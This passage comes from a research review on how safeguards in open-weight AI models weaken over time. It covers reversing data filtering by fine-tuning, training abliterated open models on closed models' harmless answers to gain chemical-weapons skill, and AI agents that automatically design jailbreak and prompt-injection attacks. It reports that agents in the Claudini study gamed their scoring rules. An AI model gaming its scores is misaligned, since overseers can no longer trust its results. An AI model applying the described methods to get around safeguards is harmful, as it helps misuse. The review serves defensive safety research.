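Two newer studies suggest that the training itself is a smaller obstacle than the numbers in *Deep Ignorance* imply. One of them, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), estimates that one fine-tuning run against the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $50 on rented chips, and describes this as enough to reverse the safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models had not quite caught up with unfiltered ones after such a run, but two or three times as much training would still cost little.

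Maiwald and colleagues experimented with protein language models, which learn from protein sequences as a chatbot learns from text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded sequences. Fully restoring the largest model cost between $47 and $79 in computing. Larger models cost more to restore, mainly because filtering had left them further behind the unfiltered models. The estimates exclude the cost of finding the data, an omission the researchers consider reasonable because most protein sequences are public. An earlier study of open biological models, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), also stresses the limits of leaving data out.

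In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to improve on filtering. They removed the most medical fifth of a training collection, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. At every fiftieth training step, they also pushed the model to predict some of the removed documents worse. They then measured how much medical text it took for each model to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model. The largest amount any attack needed was about 2 million tokens.

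| Study and model | Safeguard | Text used in the attack | Share of original training text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | Filtering | 305 million tokens | 0.06% | Still below the unfiltered model on test questions |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters | Filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% | Matched it at predicting medical text |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters | Filtering and suppression | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% | Matched it at predicting medical text |
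| Maiwald and colleagues, 3 billion parameters (proteins) | Filtering | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | 0.4% | Matched it at predicting viral proteins |

The rows differ by factors of thousands partly because the studies measured different things. A model can learn to predict the wording of medical papers long before it can answer medical questions, and Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on such questions at the end of a longer attack. Even so, 100,000 tokens is about the length of one book. In the same study, applying unlearning to the filtered model after training raised the amount needed only to 150,000 tokens. With filtering of individual words and passages, the approach of *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), the amount needed was 230,000.

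It is also unclear how the effectiveness of filtering changes with model size. As models got larger, the amount of text needed to undo plain filtering fell slightly for Glarou and Jaggi's models but rose for the protein models. Suppression became more effective with size, but all of Glarou and Jaggi's models were far smaller than the ones people worry about.

### What changes if a later system supplies the text

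The total cost of undoing a filter is roughly

C = D + T

where D is the cost of obtaining suitable text and T is the cost of training on it. For *Deep Ignorance*, T is about $50. O'Brien and colleagues guess that D could be tens of thousands of dollars, along with a good deal of expert help, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. If D were only $10,000, it would still be more than 99 percent of the total. Filtering therefore protects a model mostly through the scarcity of data, and a later system that made the data cheap would remove most of the protection without touching the training method at all.

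Collecting the excluded data already takes little effort where it is public and well organised, as protein data is. For truly hazardous subjects, it may take much more effort than collecting the WMDP papers, because few people know enough to assemble a good collection. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody has a good understanding of how the effort put into such a collection relates to the damage it does.

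A later system could lower D most easily by sorting existing text, although sorting cannot produce text that nobody has published. Developers use AI models to sort text for defence, as with the word list and classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, which together sifted more than 400 million documents. An attacker could use the same ability to find hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the text their filter removed, which would have saved an attacker some of this work.

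Labelling takes more expertise, because someone must tell accurate material from plausible nonsense. Defensive research is ahead here too. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) replaces the expert-built collections used for unlearning, which may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, with collections written by a model. If such text represents a subject well enough to make a model forget it, similar text might help teach a model that subject, though teaching requires more accuracy.

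Writing the missing text demands the most from a later system, because the system must already know the subject. The company that runs a closed system can try to prevent it from writing such text. No company has that oversight of an open model with its refusals removed, but a person who has an open model that knows the subject has less reason to teach the subject to an older model.

Errors in generated text also matter more when a model never learned the knowledge than when the knowledge is only hidden. Text that revives hidden knowledge only has to trigger recall, and the paragraphs in the 2024 study did this without containing the answers. When the text is the model's only source, the model learns its mistakes too. If a procedure depends on k details and the text gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole procedure is right with probability pᵏ. With ten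 details, that is about 35 percent at 90 percent accuracy and about 90 percent at 99 percent accuracy. A modest improvement in the model that writes the text can therefore greatly improve what the old model learns. This is the strongest reason to think that data scarcity will protect less over time.

No published experiment appears to have used text written by another AI model to restore knowledge that had been filtered out of a model's training data. The closest experiments used models whose training data had not been filtered. Hu and colleagues used GPT-written text, but the knowledge they targeted was still in the weights. In Russinovich's repair test, answers from another public model corrected some of the defended model's false details, which suggests that generated text can transfer facts from one model to another.

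The experiment would not be hard to design with a harmless subject. Researchers could take the public *Deep Ignorance* models, or smaller ones trained without medical text, and compare three kinds of fine-tuning text of equal length: real papers, text generated by a newer model, and generated text with deliberate errors. The text with errors is needed because false biology documents raised scores in O'Brien and colleagues' own tests. If accurate generated text raised scores no more than the false text, the gains would reflect test-taking habits. If it raised them nearly as much as real papers, the difficulty of undoing a filter would depend on what the best available model can write accurately and does not refuse to write.

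One finding from the protein models suggests that such a teacher would need to cover the missing subject itself. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly on those families, and what they learned from the others did little to make up for it. Even so, training a filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral examples, closed 63 percent of its original gap on viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so the filtered one stayed behind, but some of what a filter removes can evidently be rebuilt from the data it lets through.

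## An older open model trained on answers from newer closed models

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct measurement of how much an older open model can gain from a newer model's text. The study used ordinary open models whose refusals other people had already removed. Kaunismaa and colleagues fine-tuned them on a closed model's answers to harmless scientific questions, then measured how much they improved at tasks related to chemical weapons. The same open model improved more when newer closed models wrote the answers.

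An open model with its refusals removed will answer a question about chemical weapons, but usually badly. The leading closed models have far more knowledge, but their safeguards block such questions. Those safeguards don't stop someone from asking only harmless questions and training the open model on the answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues compare this with an earlier attack, in which someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and sends some of them to a closed model. That attack requires the closed model for every new task, whereas fine-tuning requires it only while the attacker collects answers. The company that runs the closed model cannot take those answers back.

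### How the experiment worked

Kaunismaa and colleagues downloaded four open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, that other people had already abliterated. In the main runs, Anthropic's closed model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 5,000 answers in a field close to the target field. An AI model first screened out any topic that might help with weapons, so that any gain would come from harmless text. Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that real attackers would not restrict themselves in this way.

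Each fine-tuned model then attempted eight tasks about making, processing or handling chemical weapons. Anthropic researchers had earlier used the same tasks to test filters meant to block help with such work.

The answers were hard to grade, because one wrong detail can make a long and otherwise good procedure useless. The existing method counted how many expected technical terms an answer contained, so it gave credit to fluent answers that would fail. Kaunismaa and colleagues developed a method they call anchored comparison, in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compares an answer with reference answers from strong models, one part of the task at a time. Scores run from 0 to 8, and a 4 means the answer is as good as the references.

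Both methods also tended to give longer answers higher scores. On one task, Claude's answers were about twice as long as those of the main open model. Kaunismaa and colleagues estimated that doubling the length could by itself have produced an apparent gain of 44 percent on their scale, more than their main result. They therefore steered all the models towards answers of about the same length and discarded answers that were much too long or too short.

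### Performance gap recovered

The study reports its results as performance gap recovered, the share of the distance between a weak and a strong model that fine-tuning closes:

performance gap recovered = (tuned − weak) / (strong − weak)

Here "weak" is the open model's score before fine-tuning, "tuned" is its score afterwards, and "strong" is the score of a closed model whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed. As an invented example, if the weak model scores 1.0 and the strong one 3.0, a tuned model that scores 1.78 has recovered 0.78 of the 2.0 points between them, or 39 percent. A tuned model that scores 2.42 has recovered 71 percent. A negative figure means that fine-tuning lowered the model's score, and a figure above 100 percent means that the tuned model scored higher than the strong one.

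Kaunismaa and colleagues calculated the figure for each task and averaged the results, weighting every task equally. They left out tasks where the strong model's lead was too small to be statistically clear.

Because the measure is relative, the same gain in points closes a larger share of the gap when the two models start close together. The measure also doesn't show whether the strong model's own answers would work in a laboratory. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested their grading on harmless questions drawn from published procedures that experts had checked. The published text scored 4.6 on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.6, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 0.8. These questions were probably harder than the weapons tasks, but a tuned model could still close the whole gap between the two models and fall well short of an expert's instructions.

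### The same weights with a better teacher

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. Every figure in the table below is a share of the gap between that model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This includes the last figure, although a newer model wrote the training text for it.

| Text used to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Textbook excerpts | −4.6% |
| Textbook sections turned into questions and answers | −1.7% |
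| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main set | 38.8% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set made to match the harmful one | 33.7% |
| Harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |

Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 4 Opus as the teacher raised the result from 38.8 to 71.1 percent. Kaunismaa and colleagues tried successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and each newer model from the same company produced a larger gain. In their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they summarize this as "No adversary innovation needed". The attacker repeats the same procedure with the newest closed model.

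The release dates make this a fair test of how older weights change in value. Meta published Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024, about six months after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about five months before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus. Someone could therefore have obtained the first result, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, on the day the weights came out. The other 32 points became possible only after the release of Claude 4 Opus.

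The 71.1 percent figure is the share of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the old model closed, not the gap to its newer teacher, Claude 4 Opus. In the invented example, if the newer teacher scored 4.0, a tuned score of 2.42 would close only 47 percent of the gap to that teacher. A fixed yardstick is still the right one for judging old weights, since it measures how far they have moved rather than how far they lag behind the newest model.

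One task also accounts for a good part of the average. On that task the tuned model far surpassed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recovering about 180 percent of the gap. If all eight tasks counted towards the average, the other seven averaged about 55 percent, which is still well above 38.8 percent but a smaller rise. Kaunismaa and colleagues also had to word their instructions to Claude 4 Opus slightly differently from those to the other teachers, so the teacher was not the only thing that changed.

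With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher, the smallest gains were mostly on tasks about producing an agent, which Kaunismaa and colleagues considered most relevant when choosing tasks to show human experts. Smaller open models also gained less. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model recovered 24.7 percent of the gap, measured from its own starting score. Measured by keyword counting, the gain for Llama 3.3 70B was 61.5 percent, but Kaunismaa and colleagues had found that method unreliable.

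### Where the gain came from

If the open models only needed practice at writing long procedures, fine-tuning on almost anything might have helped. To test this, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained the models separately on questions and answers the models had written themselves and on high school and undergraduate textbooks. Each set was roughly as large as the set from Claude. Neither produced more than a small gain, and some runs made the models worse. Converting textbook sections into questions and answers to match Claude's format did not help either.

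The textbook result suggests the closed model supplied something that introductory public text did not. Other public text might have supplied it too. Introductory textbooks contain few detailed procedures, and Kaunismaa and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the expert-checked journal articles they used to test their grading.

Fine-tuning did more than repair the damage that abliteration had done to the open model. On 20 harmless questions, the original Llama model scored 0.87 and the abliterated version scored 0.81. Fine-tuning the abliterated version raised its score to 1.41, a gain about ten times as large as the loss from abliteration.

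The open model might also have learned only to imitate a stronger model's style. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write answers in six fields, some closer to the target than others. The answers were similar in length and format, so imitation alone should have produced similar gains. But training on the closest field recovered 33.7 percent of the gap and training on the next closest recovered 28.6 percent, while training on three of the more distant fields recovered between 7.4 and 16.9 percent. The 16.9 percent figure came from training on biology and is probably inflated, because one of the eight tasks turned out to be mainly about a biological agent.

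More training examples generally helped, but not on every task. On some tasks the score levelled off after about 500 examples, while on three it was still rising at 10,000, the largest number tested. Kaunismaa and colleagues ran this experiment before introducing their controls on answer length, so longer answers may explain part of the rise. Putting examples in the prompt without fine-tuning recovered at most 17.5 percent, and adding more examples did not steadily improve the result.

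Harmless text could help a model by teaching it specific dangerous facts or by improving its general skill in the field. To separate the two, Kaunismaa and colleagues took four of the tasks and counted how many of 40 answers used a correct overall method. After fine-tuning, the share rose from zero to 11 percent on one task, fell from 23 percent to zero on another, and hardly changed on the other two. They call the rise concerning, although it amounts to only four or five answers. When they put the correct method in the prompt, the fine-tuned model generally used it at least as well as the original model. Most of the gain therefore seems to have been in skill, while the model's knowledge of particular facts improved on one task and worsened on another.

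Casper and colleagues' list of open problems for open-weight models includes the closely related question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. Kaunismaa and colleagues' results suggest that they can, at least if the developer had not removed the dangerous subject from the model's original training text.

### How much the closed model's safeguards helped

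The closed model's refusals reduced the gain. Kaunismaa and colleagues bypassed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards to collect harmful answers, removed any that mentioned the agents in the test tasks, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the rest. This recovered 50.9 percent of the gap. Training on harmless answers collected in the same way recovered 33.7 percent, about a third less.

This third may overstate the protection. The researchers had no version of Claude without safeguards, so they used a jailbroken one, which scored slightly higher than the ordinary model on harmless questions (2.85 against 2.75). If the jailbreak also improved answers to harmful questions, those answers were a little better than a model without safeguards would have given.

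Training on a newer model's answers helped the open model more than getting past an older model's refusals. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus recovered 71.1 percent, 20 points more than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers collected these two sets in different ways, but the two harmless sets from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were also collected differently from each other, were only five points apart. An attacker who asked only harmless questions and waited less than a year for the newer model would have done better than one who broke the older model's safeguards immediately. A version of Claude with additional filters blocked many harmless questions as well, but the answers it gave helped the open model about as much as those of an unfiltered version.

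### How far to trust the grading

All of these figures depend on an AI judge. To check it, Kaunismaa and colleagues paid experts in chemical weapons to compare 120 pairs of answers. The judge preferred the same answer as the experts in 88 percent of the pairs, compared with 75 percent for keyword counting and 72 percent for always choosing the longer answer. With only 120 pairs, the 88 percent figure is uncertain by about six points in either direction. The trial covered only four of the eight tasks because of limits on time and money.

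The judge did less well when the researchers had another AI model insert realistic errors, such as steps in the wrong order, into good answers. The judge penalised 50.9 percent of these errors, while keyword counting caught 10.5 percent.

Missed errors do little harm to the comparison if every model makes them equally often, but they would inflate the result if fine-tuning taught the open model to give confident details faster than correct ones. The human expert in Russinovich's tests of Fool's Gold found many missed flaws of this kind. The experts in the chemical weapons trial did see answers from the fine-tuned model, but Kaunismaa and colleagues used the trial to check the judge, not to measure the gain. Nobody tested the answers in a laboratory.

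The eight tasks all come from one area, and the error bars do not reflect how much the results would change with other tasks or subjects. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, whose model was both the main teacher and the standard of comparison. Anthropic has a commercial reason to discourage people from training on its models' answers. But the result does not make its safeguards look good, and the judge came from another company.

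### What the study did not attack

The open models' refusals were gone before the study began, so none of these experiments broke a working safeguard. The models' lack of skill limited their usefulness to an attacker, though no developer had intended this as a protection. Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how quickly that protection shrinks as the teacher models improve.

The result therefore bears only indirectly on safeguards that are hard to remove. The safety of a model trained on filtered data also depends on what the model doesn't know, but such a model starts with less knowledge, and text from a neighbouring field may not supply what is missing. The study did not include a tamper-resistant model. It does show that a later system can write better training text than the systems available when the weights were released, and that the same weights gain more from that text. This supports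 one part of the claim that attacks take fewer resources over time, whether or not an attacker would still choose the old weights over a newer open model.

### Proposed responses

Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest that companies with closed models could vet people who want advanced scientific help, or verify customers' identities and look for signs of this kind of data collection. Before release, developers of open models could test how much their model improves when trained on closed models' answers, and allow for better teacher models in the future. The researchers don't describe either strategy as perfect.

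The open model gained less from answers in fields further from the dangerous one, so a company might need to restrict only the closest field. But that field is an ordinary part of science, and restrictions would also affect its many legitimate users. All the tests of distance used answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a stronger model's answers were useful even in more distant fields, companies would have to restrict more harmless science to get the same protection.

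The test before release has a different weakness because it can't measure the gain from later teachers. If Meta had run it on Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would have found a gain of about 39 percent. Less than six months later, the gain was 71 percent. A developer would have had to allow for that rise in advance, and measurements on one main model with a handful of teachers are too few to support a forecast.

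In the slides, Kaunismaa and colleagues also raise the possibility of unlearning, or of planting false facts in open models before release. In earlier tests, fine-tuning often undid unlearning, and false documents gave no clear benefit beyond that of filtering.

Closed developers have since acted against large-scale distillation of their models' answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic bases the accusation on its own account data and other technical evidence. It also reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this is accurate, at least one company was already switching to better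 teacher models as soon as they appeared, though its aim was to improve a commercial product.

Anthropic's response includes tools that detect suspicious patterns of use and stricter checks on some types of account. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collect by about 90 to 99 percent. These are the company's own estimates for industrial campaigns. The smallest of the three campaigns in the February report involved over 150,000 exchanges, about 30 times the number of answers in the main experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, so a large cut in the total may be weak evidence of how well the defences work against someone who wants only a few thousand answers. Researchers have begun to evaluate such defences, as in *DistillGuard* (2026).

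OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* emphasises protecting the hidden reasoning that a model produces before it answers. In an internal test, automated attacks recovered this reasoning 54.0 percent of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Protecting hidden reasoning would not have prevented the results for Llama 3.3 70B, because Kaunismaa and colleagues trained the model only on visible answers.

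These measures also work only if the teacher is closed. Kaunismaa and colleagues used only closed models as stronger teachers, so they did not measure how much an older open model would gain from a newer open one.

### Replications and follow-up work

No independent team appears to have published a replication. The nearest follow-up is OpenAI's own study of cyber abilities, described in the same document. OpenAI is concerned that a model trained on harmless coding and defensive security work might learn skills that also help attackers, which is the same mechanism in another field. The study started each run from the same pretrained student model and tested how much more cyber ability the student gained from the teacher's exact reasoning than from the material users normally see, including final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use. It did not compare older and newer teachers.

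Kaunismaa and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to subjects that depend more on knowledge, such as biology. Their data give some reason to doubt it, since fine-tuning improved skill more reliably than it added correct facts. Researchers could test this in two harmless fields, one that depends more on skill and one that depends more on recall. In each field, they could train the same open model on answers from a series of closed and open teacher models. Because the fields are harmless, human experts could also grade every answer, which would remove the dependence on an AI judge.

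## AI systems that search for attacks on other models

Better training text makes only one part of an attack easier. An attacker also needs a method, and human researchers devised almost all the methods that broke tamper-resistant training. AI agents can now do some of this work, but so far researchers have tested them mainly on input attacks, which change the text a model reads, not its weights.

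### A loop that writes and tests attack methods

*Claudini*, first published in March 2026 and since revised, is the clearest demonstration. The researchers asked AI agents to improve on a well-known family of attacks. Each attack searches for a short string, usually gibberish, that makes a model give a chosen answer when added to a prompt. The search relies on calculations with the model's weights, so only someone who has the weights can run it.

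An agent started with working code for 33 published methods, their results, and a script that scored any new method under a fixed computing budget. The score, called the loss, falls as the model becomes more likely to give the chosen answer.

The agent then repeatedly read the existing methods and results, wrote a new method as a program, ran it on a computing cluster, and studied the outcome. Every new method went into the library, so later attempts could build on earlier ones. A run typically lasted about 100 attempts. The loop needed no human help, though the researchers could step in if an agent cheated or got stuck. At the end, they tested the new methods on tasks the agent had not seen.

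The agents wrote programs that find attack strings, rather than writing the strings themselves. Anyone can reuse a good program on other requests and other models.

### What the new methods achieved

The first target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight classifier from OpenAI that reads a message and decides whether it breaks a safety policy. An attack succeeds when the classifier labels a dangerous message as safe. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 developed attack methods using a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method worked on 47.5 percent of these requests, while methods from two independent Claude runs worked on 75 and 80 percent.

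The agent's figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best method from each run by its success on those same 40 requests. But the gap between 19 successes and 32 is probably too large for that to explain.

The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. The agents had never worked on prompt injection. They had practised only on three much smaller models, trying to make them print random text. Their best methods succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in all 50 test cases. The best published method succeeded in 82 percent, even after a conventional optimisation program had tuned its settings. Success only required making the model print one harmless word, which is easier than making it carry out a complicated instruction.

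The agents' best method had a lower average loss over five models than the best tuned method, 1.85 compared with 2.51. However, several published methods did better than the agents' leading methods on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta and one of the three the agents had practised on.

### Mostly old ideas in new combinations

Most of the progress came from merging parts of published methods and adjusting the settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a stuck search, and the researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm.

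In another test of the loop, the starting library had only one published method. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached a loss of 2.12 on the practice task, compared with 0.12 with the full library. Without the full library, it did worse than conventional software, which reached 1.41 by tuning the published methods. Claude could still search the web, where it found and used another published method. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the one method it had and reached a loss of 6.03, compared with 1.06 with the full library.

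Such agents therefore depend heavily on published human research. This dependence limits them less when they attack old weights, because the body of published methods keeps growing after a model's release. *Claudini* adds to it by publishing every method its agents discovered.

*AutoRISE* (2026) reports a second experiment in which an agent developed attacks on language models. An agent that could rewrite the whole attack program did best, followed by one that could only draw on a library of strategies, then one that could only change settings. The resulting strategies worked across five families of models. Both experiments suggest that much of the gain comes from letting the agent change the method itself.

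Results also depended on which agent ran the search. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Claude Opus 4.6, with a loss of 0.24 on unseen tasks against Claude's 0.26. The two models independently reached the same main idea. GLM-5.1, from Z.AI, did worse than conventional tuning. Kimi's result matters because Anthropic or OpenAI could stop their models from helping with this work, but nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy of Kimi.

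The agents also cheated. In one run, Claude stopped improving its method after about 95 versions and began exploiting the scoring rules. For instance, it got around the computing limit by starting from its best earlier string. Its training score improved, but its results on unseen requests did not. GPT-5.5 found a shortcut in the design of the practice task within eight attempts, and the researchers had to tell it not to use the shortcut. Automated search therefore still needs a score that is hard to exploit or a person who checks the results.

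### Breaking published defences from their code

An earlier benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), shows how much harder the work becomes when agents have to deal with other people's software. It contains 75 implementations of defences meant to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to matter to a person that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Of these, 51 come from real research code, and the other 24 come from a self-study course whose makers rewrote known defences to be easy to analyse.

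The agent received the code of a defence and 1,000 images, and had to alter the images without exceeding a fixed limit on the size of the changes. A defence counted as broken if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level. In a later version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer models.

| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real research defences broken |
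|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two figures people quote most often from the first version, 75 percent and 21 percent, belong to different models.

Most of the agents' attempts failed because of programming problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 20 of the 51 real defences at the first step, getting the defended classifier to run in a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defences that used an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version did not have. This protection will probably shrink as coding agents get better at working with old software. The attacks cost between about 50 cents and 4 dollars per defence.

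Carlini and colleagues put the published attack on a defence in the agent's prompt, but this did not significantly improve the agent's success rate. A year later, the agents in *Claudini* used published attacks effectively, although they had working code rather than a paper. Nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models on the benchmark, and 37 percent probably understates what current agents can do. The defences also come from a field with a poor record, in which human researchers had already broken more than thirty published ones.

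### How success depends on the gap between two models

In other automated attacks, one language model writes persuasive prompts to another, much as a human tester would, and revises them after each refusal. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested how the success of such attacks depends on the ability of the two models. They paired 22 attackers with 29 targets, for more than 600 pairs. Before the tests, they briefly fine-tuned the attackers to remove their refusals, because they would otherwise usually decline to attack other models.

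Panfilov and colleagues tested each pair on 50 harmful requests, using four published ways of writing the prompts. They counted a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts got a harmful answer, and they kept the most successful way of writing prompts for each pair. The resulting success rates reflect what a persistent attacker can achieve and are higher than a single attempt would give.

As a stand-in for ability, Panfilov and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A rise from 90 to 95 percent on an exam halves the number of errors, while a rise from 50 to 55 percent removes only a tenth of them. They therefore converted each score p to log-odds, which stretch the scale near its ends:

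logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The capability gap δ between an attacker and a target is then

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

A positive gap means that the attacker is the more able model. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a straight line through the results of all the attackers:

logit(attack success rate) = k · δ + b

Converted back to percentages, this line becomes an S-shaped curve. The success rate is close to zero when the target is much more capable than the attacker, rises steeply as the attacker's capability approaches the target's, and levels off near 100 percent. The constant b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The median values across targets, excluding a few with poor fits, were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which give a predicted success rate of 31 percent for two equally capable models.

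An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its exam score. The curve fitted to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models also came close to the results for leading closed models from Google and OpenAI, which were not used to fit it. The exam is only a proxy for attacking ability, however. Panfilov and colleagues found that success tracked scores on its social science questions more closely than scores on its science and engineering questions. They speculate that good attackers rely on persuasion and psychological insight, though the correlation can't establish this.

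### What the curve implies for a model that never improves

Panfilov and colleagues use the curve mainly to forecast how well human testers will do. They expect testers to succeed less and less often, because a person's ability stays about the same while new models improve. For published weights, the same formula forecasts that attacks will succeed more often, because the target's score stays fixed while attacking models improve.

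The table applies the median curve to an imaginary open model that scores 50 percent on the exam.

| Attacker's exam score | Predicted share of harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 80% | 83% |
| 90% | 95% |

The strongest attacker that Panfilov and colleagues tested scored about 62 percent, so the last three rows describe attackers stronger than any in the study. Better attack methods would raise the figures further. Of the four ways of writing prompts that the study compared, the stronger ones made attacks possible when the attacker was at a larger disadvantage. In the formula, abler attackers increase δ and better methods increase b, and a fixed target can't be changed to counter either.

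They conclude that companies should retest the systems they already run when a much stronger open model is released. A company can then repair or replace a system that fails, but a developer can't do this for weights it has already published.

The three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 resisted much stronger attackers than their exam scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama 2 was known for refusing too much, including some harmless requests, and the Llama 3 model seems to have been trained against attacks of this kind. Later Llama models followed the general trend again. The exceptions show that protection doesn't have to fall steeply, since extensive safety training can hold off more capable attackers for longer, though it also made Llama 2 less useful.

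The curve is also based on the assumption that a model's general ability determines how well it attacks. Panfilov and colleagues warn that someone might train a weaker model into a much stronger attacker, and its exam score would then underestimate how well it attacks.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on weights

The agents in *Claudini* and the attackers in the study by Panfilov and colleagues attacked the target model only through its input. Someone who has downloaded a chat model seldom needs such attacks, because abliteration or a short fine-tuning run removes refusals for all requests at once, whereas an input attack has to succeed again on each request.

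Resistance to persuasion is also weak evidence of resistance to fine-tuning, and vice versa. Llama 2 resisted persuasion unusually well, but Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work that used fine-tuning to cheaply remove refusals from its 13-billion-parameter version.

Input attacks on open-weight models matter mainly when someone other than the attacker runs the model. If a company filters its service with a public classifier, attackers can practise on their own copy, and the company may not notice until they try the resulting attacks on its service. *Claudini* describes the potential for high-risk misuse as limited, partly because its methods require access to the target's weights, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

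None of these studies had agents search for fine-tuning attacks on a tamper-resistant model. TamperBench came closest, with an automated search that tried variants of each tampering attack but could not rewrite the attacks themselves. Agents easily outdid conventional tuning on input attacks, so they might also find tampering attacks that TamperBench missed. But TamperBench already found a severe attack on every model it tested, so a better search would matter mostly for stronger future defences.

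The loop may work less well on weights. In *Claudini*, a program can calculate the loss exactly in moments, but it is much harder to score whether a tampered model gives correct help with something dangerous. The AI judge used by Kaunismaa and colleagues missed many errors, and false documents raised multiple-choice scores in *Deep Ignorance*. The agents readily exploited flaws in their scoring rules, so an agent trying to score well on measures like these could produce a model whose answers are convincing but wrong.

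A better attack method would do little against data filtering, because the attacker has to teach the model the subject that was filtered out, and most of the effort is in finding suitable text. An AI agent could reduce that effort only if it discovered a way to teach the subject from far less text.

### GPT-Red and the defender's version of the loop

Developers can use the same kind of search to strengthen models before release. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacking model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its results.)

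The training pits an attacking model against a defending model. The attacker receives a task in which it may alter one thing the defender will read, such as a search result or an email. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. The attacker earns a reward if the attack is valid and the defender obeys it, while the defender earns a reward for ignoring the attack and finishing its original task. Training then updates both models. Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against many defenders at once, because an attacker that faced only one tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks.

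One test compared the finished GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with human testers on scenarios from a public prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had a single try and no access to the defender. It did better when it could practise on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and clearly outperformed it, which supports the warning that judging a model by its general ability underestimates how well it can attack after special training. People may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

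Two of the results concern fixed targets facing improving attackers. Wallace and colleagues saved copies of the attacker and the defender at several stages of one training run, then tested each attacker against each defender. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every defender, including the early ones. The researchers also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against earlier models in the GPT-5 series, where the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often. Both results involve prompt injection and models from a single company, but they agree with the forecast from the capability curve.

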